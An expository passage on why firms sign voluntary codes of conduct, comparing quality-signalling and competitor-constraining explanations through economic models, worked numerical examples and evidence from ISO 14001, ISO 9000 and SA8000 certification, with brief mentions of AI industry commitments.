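# Why firms adopt voluntary codes of conduct: signalling quality or constraining competitors

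## What a voluntary code is and why adopting one needs explaining

A voluntary code of conduct is a published set of rules that a firm commits to follow though no law requires it to. A firm that publicly commits to a code is called a signatory. Firms have signed codes on factory labour, chemical safety, advertising, bribery and, more recently, the development of artificial intelligence. Observers disagree about why firms sign, because following a code usually costs money that competitors can save by not signing.

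The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) similarly describes a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law or regulation, that defines the behaviour of traders "who undertake to be bound" by it. The European Union's consolidated text (2026) still excludes rules imposed by law. The undertaking matters as much as the absence of a legal duty, so a firm that follows good practice without promising anyone that it will does not have a code.

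Firms can come under pressure to adopt a "voluntary" code. *Private Initiatives for Corporate Responsibility* (2001), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concluded that some codes were more voluntary than others. Campaigners could threaten a clothing retailer that had a famous brand, while a firm unknown to the public felt little pressure. Pressure also varied by country. When OECD staff telephoned nine French clothing firms with major brands in 1999, only one knew that codes of conduct existed, although many American clothing companies were issuing them at the time.

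### Who writes codes

Codes differ first in their authorship, and four kinds matter here.

- A single firm writes rules for itself or its suppliers. The AI developer Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models.
- A trade association writes rules for its members, as the American chemical industry's association did with Responsible Care.
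- A group that includes outside organisations writes the rules. In the Ethical Trading Initiative, British companies, trade unions and charities share a code on working conditions at suppliers.
- A government brokers a pledge and firms sign it, as AI companies did with the White House commitments of 2023.

Business alone issued most of the 246 codes in the OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), with 118 from individual companies and 92 from business associations. Another 32 came from partnerships with unions, campaign groups or other outsiders, and four from intergovernmental organisations. These shares describe the OECD's collection, not all codes. The OECD built on an earlier inventory of 233 codes, also called *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (Fliess and Matsudaira, 1999). For that inventory, Fliess and Matsudaira asked 77 contacts to name codes they thought significant, and only 28 had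 replied by the first cut-off date.

Some codes came from outside business. The first chapter of *A Public Role for the Private Sector* (2001), a book on industry self-regulation, traces this model to the Sullivan Principles for companies in apartheid South Africa and the MacBride Principles for companies in Northern Ireland.

Who wrote a code is relevant to why firms adopt it, because it shows who has agreed with whom. A firm that writes its own code has received no promise from competitors in return, whereas an association's code is an agreement among competitors from the start, which brings both opportunities and legal risks.

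### How codes are built

Five design features recur in every later argument about motive.

The rules in a voluntary code can govern procedures, such as training staff or publishing a report, or results, such as keeping emissions below a ceiling. Among the environmental codes that the OECD examined, 36% mentioned employee training, awareness or dialogue, and only 18% mentioned measurable objectives. Of the same codes, 68% contained a promise to comply with the law and 21% a promise to exceed it. Promising to obey the law adds little cost for a firm that already does so, and the adoption of a fair number of codes may therefore need no elaborate explanation.

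Then there is the matter of who checks. Fliess and Matsudaira found provision for external monitoring in 27% of partnership codes, 15% of association codes and just three of the 107 company codes. Company codes mostly left the checking to the company's own staff or did not mention it. (Some firms kept their procedures in separate manuals, so these counts probably understate what firms did.)

Breaching a voluntary code can still have consequences, and these vary from code to code. Of the 233 codes, 52 provided for corrective action, 39 for ending a contract or business relationship, and 58 for other measures such as dismissing staff or expelling a member from an association. Codes that set targets, for instance on greenhouse gases, usually required progress reports but attached no consequence to missing the target. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems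 once they are in use, self-regulation in the AI industry is enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

The law can penalise a firm for breaking a code it adopted voluntarily. Under the European Union directive, a trader that breaks its code commits a misleading practice if the commitment is firm and verifiable, the trader has indicated in its marketing that the code binds it, and the breach is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. The directive's annex (2005) also bans outright any false claim to be a signatory. A firm can therefore lower its legal risk by writing "we aspire to" instead of "we will", so the wording of a commitment is some evidence of how much legal risk the firm meant to take. By contrast, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, does not enforce compliance with voluntary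 industry codes.

Who may join matters because membership can be valuable. Some associations make adherence a condition of membership, and some codes give subscribers the right to display a logo. A firm that is expelled then loses something that buyers or regulators can see. But restricting membership can also keep competitors out, which is one reason the ACCC tells industries to seek its authorisation for code rules that may be anti-competitive.

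Finally, codes can differ in their terms of withdrawal. A code may let a signatory leave at any time or only after notice, or it may contain a release clause, which lets the signatory relax its commitment if competitors do not keep a comparable one. Fliess and Matsudaira recorded monitoring, sanctions and logos for each code in their inventory but not the terms of exit, so their figures cannot show how common release clauses were.

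### Why signing is a puzzle

Suppose two firms sell much the same product at the same price, and one signs a code that adds 2% to its costs. Its competitor avoids that cost and can keep the saving as profit or cut its price and take customers. On the simplest view of business, the signatory has made a mistake. Lyon (2003), in *"Green" Firms Bearing Gifts*, an article on voluntary environmental programmes for the magazine *Regulation*, pointed out that a more cynical view does little to explain the decision either. Economists had long known that some firms welcome regulation because it hurts their competitors, but that strategy uses the power of the state to raise other firms' costs, while a voluntary code begins by raising the firm's own.

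Good conduct may pay for itself, as it did in a project Lyon describes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical at a plant in Michigan, where toxic emissions fell by 37% and Dow saved $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and all of them declined. They may have disliked the idea of campaigners inside their plants, so the refusals do not prove that the savings were rare, but they make it hard to believe that managers everywhere saw an easy way to save money through cleaner production.

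Other firms also bear some of the cost. Half the codes in the 1999 inventory covered contractors, and a retailer that requires decent conditions in its suppliers' factories may leave the suppliers to pay for them. This only partly resolves the puzzle, because the suppliers will try to recover the cost by charging higher prices.

Three features of markets explain why a code might be worth having and why firms might still fail to adopt one.

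Hidden quality is a property of a product or a firm that buyers care about but cannot observe. For example, a shopper cannot tell by looking at a shirt whether a child sewed it. A careful firm earns no more than a careless one unless it can convincingly show buyers the difference.

A product can harm people who neither buy nor sell it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that enables people to create non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Better information for buyers does less to prevent such harm, because a buyer who fully understands it may still not pay to prevent it.

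Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and that each is tempted to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the loss. As an invented example, suppose that an industry has ten equal firms, and that a precaution costs a firm 2 and reduces the industry's expected losses by 10, spread evenly. A firm that acts alone pays 2 and gets back 1. If all ten act, and the benefits add up, each pays 2 and gets back 10. Each firm would therefore like a code to exist, but would do better still by staying outside it while the others followed it. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992), an article on trade association codes, identifies free riding as the economic obstacle to industry self-regulation and antitrust law as the legal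 one.

### Signal or constraint

The two explanations at issue place the signatory's reward in different people's hands.

On the signalling account, outsiders such as buyers, investors or the public reward firms for signing a code. They cannot observe a firm's quality directly, but they can infer it from signing, which is visible and costly. Signing works as a quality signal because it costs a low-quality firm more than a high-quality one. If it cost both the same, both would sign and outsiders would learn nothing.

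On the constraint account, a firm benefits from adopting a code because the code changes its competitors' conduct or costs. But "constraining competitors" has two senses, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

A firm may adopt a code because it burdens competitors more than the firm itself. A firm that already meets a standard, or can meet it cheaply, gains when rivals have to meet it too, even if its own costs rise a little. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Since rivals can decline to sign a voluntary code, this works only if something else imposes the standard on them, such as a later law, a large customer's purchasing rules or a condition of association membership.

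In the other sense, the code is a limit that competitors each accept on the understanding that the others will keep to it. No firm has to come out ahead of the others. The introduction to *A Public Role for the Private Sector* (2001) uses this sense when it lists, among the attractions of a widely adopted standard, that it would stop other corporations from gaining a competitive advantage. In the example of the ten firms, this kind of code takes each firm from a loss of 1 to a gain of 8.

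A firm may sign a code to burden its rivals or to secure a shared limit, and these motives lead to different conduct. If a new technique makes compliance cheap for everyone, a firm that signed to burden its rivals loses its advantage, so it should keep any such technique to itself if it can. A firm that signed for the shared limit should welcome the technique and has reason to share it, because cheap compliance makes defection less tempting. It will also want its competitors inspected and may want a release clause in case they cheat.

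Support for legislation is a poor test of a firm's motive, since either motive can lead a firm to ask for a law that binds everyone. The details of the law it asks for reveal more. Lyon reports that an executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa spoke in favour of mandatory climate legislation and stressed that the allocation of emission permits should take past progress into account. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from a 1990 benchmark. Its position is consistent with seeking an advantage over competitors, though a firm that had cut emissions early might also think it fair to get credit for doing so.

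### Stated reasons, motives and effects

Firms' own explanations for signing voluntary codes are thin. Most of the code texts in the OECD review gave no economic reason. Protecting or enhancing reputation appeared in 51 of the 246 codes, customer loyalty in 21 and control of legal risks in 14. The review also cites a 1999 survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, which asked 106 large companies to justify having an ethics code. They ranked legal issues and the need for common principles in global markets highest, reputation somewhat lower, and public relations much lower. Reputation therefore leads in the documents that firms write for the public but ranks lower when a researcher asks firms directly. The samples differ, so little should be read into the gap, but neither source seems to be a reliable guide to motive.

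Firms are also more willing to admit some motives than others. A company may happily write that its reputation gives it an advantage over competitors, but it has good reason not to write that it chose a rule because a competitor would struggle to meet it. Such a statement would embarrass it publicly and might interest an antitrust authority. We would therefore expect companies not to mention constraining competitors, whether or not the constraint account is true.

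A firm's conduct alone does not show its motive. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, Baron (2001) distinguished profit-seeking, altruism, and threats from activists as three sources of the same socially useful behaviour. Researchers therefore have to infer motive from several kinds of evidence, chiefly who signs a code, how they design it, and what signatories do when keeping it becomes expensive.

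Whether a code changes conduct is a separate question from why firms adopted it. Baron later separated the two in *The economics and politics of corporate social performance* (2009), written with Maretno Harjoto and Hoje Jo, by using "social performance" for activities beyond what the law requires and "social responsibility" only for those a firm undertakes out of moral duty. A code adopted out of self-interest can still do good. The OECD analysis gives an example of good intentions going wrong among the makers of footballs in Pakistan. After campaigners revealed that children were stitching the balls, suppliers were told to stop employing them at once, and did. Many of the children had come from surrounding areas to work, and they ended up on the streets with no one to look after them.

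Arya and Salk (2006), in *Cross-Sector Alliance Learning and Effectiveness of Voluntary Codes of Corporate Social Responsibility*, allow that codes can be effective and that they can be largely symbolic reactions to criticism. Symbolic adoption means signing a code without changing the conduct it covers. The OECD concluded in 2001 that codes do change business behaviour, but mainly by arguing that very large companies cannot comply with anything unless they have formal systems. That argument suggests codes are necessary for good conduct in such companies but leaves open whether they are enough. The record for AI is short, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have adopted voluntarily. Researchers can measure what companies did after signing, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary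 Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does by scoring each company, but a high score is compatible with any of the motives described here.

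## Codes as signals of quality

The signalling explanation depends on three premises: buyers cannot see the quality they care about, they would pay more for it if they could see it, and complying with the code costs a careless firm more than a careful one. If any of these is false, a firm may still have other reasons to sign, but it cannot expect to charge more by revealing its quality.

### The three premises

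In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained how hidden quality affects a market, with used cars as his example. Sellers know whether their cars are sound but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so the price falls and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case, only bad cars remain on sale.

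A "credence good" is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Much of what voluntary codes cover, such as the treatment of factory workers, fits that description. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim argue that warranties and reputation, the usual remedies for hidden quality, work badly for such goods. A warranty pays out when the buyer discovers a fault, which may never happen. Economists often consider certification by an independent third party the only remedy. Large buyers have less trouble judging quality, because a retailer can send its own inspectors to a factory.

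Some of the best figures on whether buyers would pay come from the clothing trade. In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke (2018) used the records of a sourcing agent, a company that finds factories in developing countries for retailers in rich ones. The agent's auditors spent a day or two in each factory, graded it from A to D against a code of labour and environmental standards, and reported the grade to prospective importers. They compared changes in orders at factories that reached a passing grade (A or B) with changes at other factories. Across more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries, passing was associated with a 4% increase in annual orders, with a margin of error from 1% to 7%.

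A 4% gain in sales is a small reward. A factory with $1 million of annual orders would sell $40,000 more and, at a 10% profit margin, earn only $4,000 more in profit. The effect also appeared mainly in clothing, which campaigners against sweatshops had targeted for three decades, so buyers may reward good conduct only where someone has made bad conduct embarrassing. Only 28% of the yearly factory records in the main sample showed a passing grade. Most factories evidently either did not think the gain was worth the effort or could not improve enough to pass.

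The remaining premise comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. A degree can identify able people even when the course teaches nothing useful, but only if studying is easier for them than for others.

Codes meet this condition less often than one might think. One example is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) put the initial cost of setting up such a system and having it audited at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. But careful firms have to pay this as well as careless ones. A high fee mostly deters small firms, and in their data plants with more employees were more likely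 to obtain the certificate. A careless firm faces extra costs only because it has to improve its practices before it can pass, or because an auditor may uncover violations that a regulator could then punish.

### A worked example

Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful and half are careless. Buyers pay 10 for a careful firm's product and 4 for a careless firm's, but when they cannot tell the firms apart, they pay the average, 7.

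In this example, an audited code costs a careful firm 2 and a careless firm 8. A careful firm that signs receives 10 and keeps 8, more than the 4 it would get if buyers thought it was careless. A careless firm that signs also receives 10 but keeps only 2, so it is better off not signing and receiving 4. Only careful firms sign, so buyers can rely on the signature. Economists call this a separating outcome.

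Suppose instead that the code is unaudited and costs every firm 1, because signing takes little more than a press release. Both kinds of firm sign, so buyers learn nothing and the price stays at 7, leaving each firm with 6. No firm refuses, because buyers would take a refusal as a sign of carelessness and pay 4. Economists call this a pooling outcome.

| | Careful firm keeps | Careless firm keeps | Can buyers tell them apart? |
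| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No code | 7 | 7 | No |
| Audited code | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Unaudited code | 6 | 6 | No |

The unaudited code survives, although every firm would be better off without it, because buyers draw conclusions about any firm that refuses to sign. If they drew none, all the firms could decline and keep 7, but no single firm can change what buyers believe. An entire industry's signing and renewing a code is therefore no evidence that the code informs anybody.

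The premium for being thought careful is 10 minus 4, or 6. A code separates the firms if it costs careful ones less than 6 and careless ones more than 6. A code that meets this condition may cost careful firms very little.

Careful firms do not always gain from a working signal. If nine firms in ten were careful, buyers who could not tell which ones were careful would pay 9.4, more than the 8 a careful firm keeps under the audited code. In this example, careful firms gain from the code only when they make up less than two-thirds of the industry. A firm that wants to signal therefore probably thinks most of its competitors are worse than the public supposes.

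The industry gains nothing overall either. The average firm keeps 6 under the audited code, the same as under the unaudited one, because careful firms gain 1 each and careless firms lose 3. A signal creates value only if it changes what firms do. It may keep careful firms in business. For example, if careful production cost 7.5, careful firms would leave a market that paid them 7 but stay in one that left them 8 after the cost of the code. A signal may also persuade careless firms to reform. If the cost of genuine reform fell from 8 to 5, careless firms would reform and sign, and buyers would be right to pay every firm 10. The whole industry would have signed in that case too, so an outsider could not tell from the number of signatories whether the careless firms had reformed or were pretending.

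### When one firm exceeds the law

In *Toward a Theoretical Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* (1995), Seema Arora and Shubhashis Gangopadhyay offered a related explanation for why some firms pollute less than the law allows. In their model, two firms first choose how clean to be and then set their prices. All customers prefer a cleaner product, but richer customers will pay more for it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the keenest customer would pay 9 more for the cleaner product, the least interested would pay nothing extra, and the rest are spread evenly between them. Each customer buys one unit from one of two firms, and production costs nothing. If both firms are equally clean, they can compete only on price and undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If one is cleaner, it charges 6 and sells to the keenest two-thirds of customers, while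 the other charges 3 and sells to the remaining third. Per customer in the market, the clean firm earns 4 and the dirty firm earns 1. The clean firm would therefore spend up to 4 per customer on cleaning up, even if no law required it and the firm did not care about the environment.

The dirty firm also benefits, because the difference between the products spares it a price war. The clean firm loses its premium if the dirty firm copies it. Arora and Gangopadhyay found that a legal minimum that forces the dirty firm to improve can lead the clean firm to improve further to stay ahead.

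Customers in this model can see how clean each firm is, so no firm is signalling in the strict sense. The model explains why a firm would want to be cleaner than the law requires. A code becomes useful as a signal when customers cannot see this difference. The model also offers a way to test a firm's motive, because a firm that signs to stand out should be content if its competitors stay out and disappointed if they all sign.

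### Codes as clubs

Potoski and Prakash use the economic theory of clubs to explain why a careful firm would join a programme rather than simply behave well and say so. A club gives its members a benefit that it can deny to outsiders and that one member can enjoy without using it up for the others. A swimming pool with a membership fee is the usual example. In a "green club", the benefit is the shared reputation that goes with the club's name.

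An outsider who has never heard of a factory may recognise ISO 14001 and can form a view of the factory from its certificate without investigating it. The factory benefits from a reputation built by other members' conduct. In return, it pays for its first certification, which Potoski and Prakash compare to an initiation fee, and then bears the continuing costs of following the rules, which they compare to membership dues. They distinguish the reward for membership from the savings that some firms make by polluting less, because a firm could make those savings without joining.

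Larger clubs have better-known names, and each member's share of the cost of building the name falls as more firms join. Past some point, though, adding members weakens the signal. Potoski and Prakash note that if every firm belongs, membership does little to distinguish the good ones. A member that wants to signal its quality should then favour stricter entry rules or move to a more demanding code.

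Clubs also recreate free riding among their own members. A member that neglects the rules saves money at once, while all members share the damage to the club's reputation. ISO 14001 had weak protection against this. It admitted any firm willing to set up the required system, including firms with poor legal records, and it seemed to have no means of punishing members that broke its rules. Firms could declare their own compliance, although ISO strongly encouraged outside audits.

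### Who is supposed to notice

So far, "buyers" has meant anyone whose good opinion is worth money to a firm. These groups differ greatly in what they can check.

Consumers can check very little. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, and only one described the certificate as a message to consumers. Another thought suppliers noticed it but doubted that most consumers recognised it. Business customers are better informed and can demand more. Ford, for example, was requiring its suppliers to obtain certification to ISO 14001, an otherwise voluntary standard.

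Investors can read a firm's accounts but cannot see how it handles risks that have not yet materialised. A certificate might help, and several farms in Iowa formed a certified cooperative in the hope of attracting investment in biotechnology research. Insurers can better judge how a firm handles risk because they can demand documents and an inspection before offering cover, and they see the claims afterwards. A public code can save an insurer some work but is unlikely to persuade one that has reason to doubt it.

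Applicants have to take a firm's code largely on trust, but after a few months in the job they can see whether colleagues follow it. If a firm signs a code to attract conscientious staff and then ignores it, the people it hired can see this and are likely to object.

Regulators hold their own inspection records, so a certificate adds little to what they know about a firm's past. It may still say something about its intentions. All nine American environmental regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought that ISO 14001 indicated some degree of commitment. One, from Wisconsin, called it the "gold standard" among programmes of its type but said that very few regulators would simply wave certified plants through. (A firm may also want to convince a government that a standard is practicable so that the government will impose it on competitors, which is a different strategy.)

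A code's design offers some evidence about its intended audience. A logo and a general statement of values may be enough to persuade shoppers, but a firm that hopes to influence an insurer or a large customer has reason to pay for inspections and share the results.

### Tests on certified firms

If certification works as a quality signal, certified firms should have been better than others before they certified. They should gain customers afterwards, and gain most where customers had found it hardest to judge firms' quality. The theory does not require their conduct to improve.

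Ann Terlaak and Andrew King tested the predictions about customers in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), which followed American manufacturing plants over eleven years. ISO 9000 is a family of standards for a firm's quality control procedures, and certificates cover those procedures, not the product. Plants grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers. This last result is the most persuasive, because a plant that grew only by becoming more efficient would have no particular reason to grow faster where buyers knew less.

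Evidence from financial results is similar but harder to interpret. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* covered all publicly traded American manufacturers with the certificate from 1987 to 1997. Three years after certification, they were doing significantly better than every comparison group of similar firms, although the size and timing of the gain varied by group. Better management would produce this result as readily as a better reputation would. Gavin Dick of Kent Business School reviewed the literature on ISO 9001, the current standard in the family, and concluded that the benefit one can safely credit to certification itself is lower waste.

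The evidence on which firms adopt ISO 14001 is contradictory. Michael Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which examined thousands of American manufacturing plants, found that the standard attracted companies with superior environmental performance and that they improved further after adopting it. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 facilities, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They found that plants that had broken air pollution rules for part of 1995 and 1996 were more likely to certify than plants that had broken them throughout that period or not at all. Plants with higher toxic emissions were also more likely to certify, at least up to a point.

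A research summary published by the EPA, the American environmental regulator, suggests how both findings could be true. Certified plants tended to perform poorly within their industries, but they belonged to relatively clean industries and outperformed the other plants of their own companies. The answer therefore depends heavily on the comparison, and Toffel warns that his own results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance. The summary also reports that, contrary to prediction, the researcher found no sign that signalling depended on how much other information about environmental performance was available. This is in some tension with Terlaak and King's result, though the two findings concern different standards.

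The plants with the best records may not have needed a certificate. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a firm that always obeys the law may already have a good reputation, while one that never does may find the cost too high, so firms in the middle have the most to gain. The plan for the EPA research project likewise anticipated that in some industries only average performers would certify. A certificate in those industries would rule out the worst firms but would not identify the best.

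Firms may also use codes to signal an effort to improve rather than high quality. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, found that suppliers geographically or culturally distant from their customers were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, as one would expect if certificates replace first-hand knowledge. They found no evidence that certification indicated superior environmental performance, and concluded that suppliers used it to show customers they were trying to improve.

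There is some evidence that certified plants improved. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the share of time a plant spent out of compliance with air pollution rules by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over 2000 and 2001. This is a large effect, since the average plant was out of compliance 11% of the time, but the margin of error runs from about 1 to 14 points. The estimate also relies on a statistical correction for plants choosing whether to certify, which could be wrong if it models that choice poorly.

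The closest match to the theory comes from China, where *Self-Regulation for Reputation-Sensitive Buyers* (Distelhorst, Stroehle and Yang, 2025) examined large Chinese firms' adoption of SA8000, a certificate of decent working conditions, in the early 2000s. According to a summary of the research, *Companies That Self-Regulate Benefit In Commercial Ways Too*, the researchers matched records of 199 firms certified between 1998 and 2008 to government surveys of wages and exports. *Evaluating the Impact of SA 8000 Certification* (Hiscox, Schwartz and Toffel, 2008) had earlier described a continuing dispute over whether such schemes were real progress or merely symbolic.

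The certified firms had paid higher wages than comparable firms before they were certified. After certification they hired more workers and sold more abroad, where buyers worry more about their reputations. Domestic sales did not rise significantly, and Distelhorst and colleagues found no evidence that certification raised wages further. This is very nearly Spence's model, in which a degree identifies able people without making them abler. The comparison between foreign and domestic sales is especially useful because a firm that had merely become better run should have sold more in both markets. It does not rule out that some firms had already decided to expand their exports and obtained the certificate as part of that plan. Certification could also have improved other working conditions, such as safety, without raising wages.

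Even a successful signal may not be very profitable. *Performance implications of SA8000 certification* (Orzes, Jia and colleagues) compared certified listed companies with similar uncertified ones and found gains in sales and labour productivity but not in profitability. *The Impact of CSR Certification on Firm Profitability, Wages and Sales* (Huber, Abramuszkinová Pavlíková and Basovníková, 2017) studied a small set of Italian manufacturers certified in 2009 or 2010 and found no effect on profits or wages. Perhaps the cost of certification absorbs most of the extra revenue. If so, firms may keep the certificate mainly because they would lose customers without it.

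### Symbolic adoption

The main objection to the signalling account is symbolic adoption, in which a firm signs a code and collects the reward without changing its conduct. A firm could easily do this with the code in the worked example because nobody audits it.

The term, however, covers two kinds of firm that sign and carry on as before. Careless firms mislead their customers by signing, while careful firms tell them the truth and have nothing to change. The Chinese exporters look more like careful firms, at least on wages. Researchers need a firm's record from before it signed to tell the two kinds apart, because they can't do so by measuring only its conduct after signing or only the change in its conduct.

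Auditing alone does not answer the objection. In *Written Testimony of Scott Nova*, a submission to the US Congress on labour standards, Nova (2024) pointed to factories that had been through many social audits for Western brands, and cited two long critical studies of private regulation. Distelhorst and Locke accept that audits have well-known defects. An audit covers one or two days at a factory, depends on the auditor's training, and is a poor way to judge whether workers are free to organise. The certifying body may also be corrupt, a concern that Distelhorst and colleagues took seriously in China before finding that certified firms did pay better.

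A weak audit can support a strong signal if the penalty for exposure is large enough. In the worked example, suppose a careless firm can fake compliance at a cost of 1. If nobody exposes it, it receives 10 and keeps 9. If somebody does, it receives only 4 and also pays a penalty. With no penalty, faking is unprofitable only if the chance of exposure is above five in six, which is more than most inspection systems could achieve. With a penalty of 4, the necessary chance falls to one in two, and with a penalty of 19 it falls to one in five. The penalty can come from the code's sponsor, but lost customers, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation would work as well. Keeping audit results confidential removes much of this deterrent.

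Comparisons between programmes give this reply some support. Toffel contrasts the improvement he found under ISO 14001 with the results of earlier programmes that had no independent verification, and suggests that verification may be necessary. Potoski and Prakash cite one such programme, a voluntary climate programme whose members, all electric utilities, cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than non-members did. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a similar case, though its membership is more complicated. These programmes also differed in their members and aims, so the contrast is only suggestive.

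Outside pressure also affects which codes firms choose and whether they follow them. *Stakeholder Pressures as Determinants of CSR Strategic Choice* studied companies' decisions to join the United Nations Global Compact and the Global Reporting Initiative, and found that the choice between symbolic and substantive codes depended on who was pressing the company, how hard, and what resources it had to respond. Similarly, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) found that codes and monitoring at suppliers to multinational companies were more likely to be associated with better working conditions where the supplier also faced pressure to comply from institutions in its own country.

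## Codes as a way to raise competitors' costs

A firm can profit from a code even if signing doesn't improve its reputation, because a code that raises competitors' production costs lets the firm take some of their customers or raise its own price. The firm must gain more from its competitors' higher costs than it loses from its own, and something must oblige competitors to follow a code they could have refused to sign.

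### When higher costs are profitable

The general argument comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), which compares the strategy with predatory pricing. A firm using predatory pricing sells at a loss until its smaller rivals close. It loses money faster than they do because it sells more, and it recovers the money only if they close and it can then charge more. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to sell at a loss. Higher costs make the rivals cut output, so the market price rises at once, and the firm can gain even if none of them closes.

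Salop and Scheffman analysed an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The small firms take the market price as given and produce until the cost of one more unit (the marginal cost) equals that price. A rule that raises their marginal cost makes them produce less, and the price rises. The dominant firm is sure to gain if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

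How far the price rises depends on buyers and on the small firms. Let *s* be the dominant firm's market share, *d* the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *f* the percentage by which the small firms expand output when the price rises by 1%. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by this fraction of the increase in the small firms' marginal cost:

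(1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *d*)

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, *f* is 2 and *d* is 0.5. The fraction is then 0.62, so a rule that adds 10 cents to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by about 6 cents. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost. If buyers were more willing to go without and *d* were 2, the price would rise by only about 3 cents. The strategy therefore suits products that buyers find hard to give up.

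An audit fee is a fixed cost that does not change the cost of producing one more unit, so it affects the price only if it makes some firms close or discourages new ones from entering. The cost of ISO 14001 certification is also fixed in this sense, and it burdens small plants most.

A costly rule can benefit a whole industry, including the competitors whose costs it raises, at customers' expense. Salop and Scheffman point out that where newcomers cannot easily enter and buyers are insensitive to price, a rule that burdens every firm equally can raise the price by more than it raises average costs.

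An article in the Cato Review of Business & Government argued that theories of raising rivals' costs were no more valid than the widely discarded stories about predatory pricing. This criticism is especially strong for voluntary codes. Salop and Scheffman's strategy looked more credible than predatory pricing because the firm did not have to lose money first. But a firm that adopts a costly code before its competitors have to follow it does lose money first, and it recovers the loss only if they are later required to comply.

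### How a code reaches firms that never signed

Legislation is the most complete way to extend a code to every firm, because it turns the code, or the practice behind it, into a rule that covers both existing competitors and newcomers. But the signatory loses control of the text, and legislators may set a stricter limit than it wanted or tax the profits it hoped to make.

Large buyers can have a similar effect without any law. Ford's insistence on ISO 14001 left its suppliers little choice, whatever they thought of the standard. Buyers can also abandon a product. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which scientists suspected of damaging the ozone layer, as propellants in its aerosol cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter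 of the chemical producer DuPont's CFC business at risk. But buyers' requirements bind only the firms that need those buyers, and European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols in Europe.

Firms can also raise competitors' costs through suppliers. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, recounts an allegation that in 1914 Alcoa contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from rival aluminium producers. Salop and Scheffman cite the retailer Broadway-Hale, which may have induced suppliers to boycott a competing shop, Klor's. Neither firm needed a code, but an industry code that required members to deal only with each other could have the same effect and look more legitimate.

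Codes can also raise competitors' costs through the courts, though this route is weaker. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care and may treat an industry code as evidence of what reasonable care involves. A firm that never signed the code could then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. But the code is only evidence, and the firm may be able to show that its own precautions were adequate. The extra cost also falls mainly on firms whose products cause harm that a victim can prove, so a firm that expects to avoid accidents or lawsuits may ignore it.

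A trade association can make compliance a condition of membership, but this puts pressure on a competitor only as far as it values membership. Suppose membership is worth 3 a year to each firm, and a new code costs an efficient member 1 and an inefficient one 5. The inefficient firm resigns, losing 3 instead of 5. Buyers' requirements have the same limit, since a supplier can give up the customer. A firm that wants to burden its competitors heavily therefore has good reason to prefer a law, which they can escape only by leaving the market.

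If a government cares about the public, the firm has to give it a reason to pass such a law beyond the firm's own profit.

### Adopting early to persuade the government

In 1995, Arora and Gangopadhyay modelled competition between a clean firm and a dirty one, and suggested in passing that firms might exceed a standard to show lawmakers that it could be tightened for the whole industry. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008), Denicolò worked out when this would succeed. The firm in his model changes its technology rather than signing a code, but following a code would also show lawmakers that the standard could be tightened.

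The model has two firms, two periods and a government that wants to maximise social welfare, meaning consumers' gains plus profits minus the harm from pollution. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a clean one, which raises firm 1's cost per unit by θ and firm 2's by the larger amount θ + *c*. Both firms know whether θ is low or high, but the government does not.

1. In the first period there is no regulation. Firm 1 chooses a technology, and the government sees its choice. Firm 2 stays with the dirty technology because it has nothing to gain from stricter rules.
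2. The government revises its estimate of the cost. If firm 1 has adopted the clean technology at its own expense, the government may infer that θ is low.
3. At the start of the second period, the government decides whether to require the clean technology. If it does, both firms must comply, and firm 2 bears the greater cost.

Firm 2 also knows the true cost, but the government would learn nothing from its objection, because Firm 2 would say that compliance was expensive whether or not it was.

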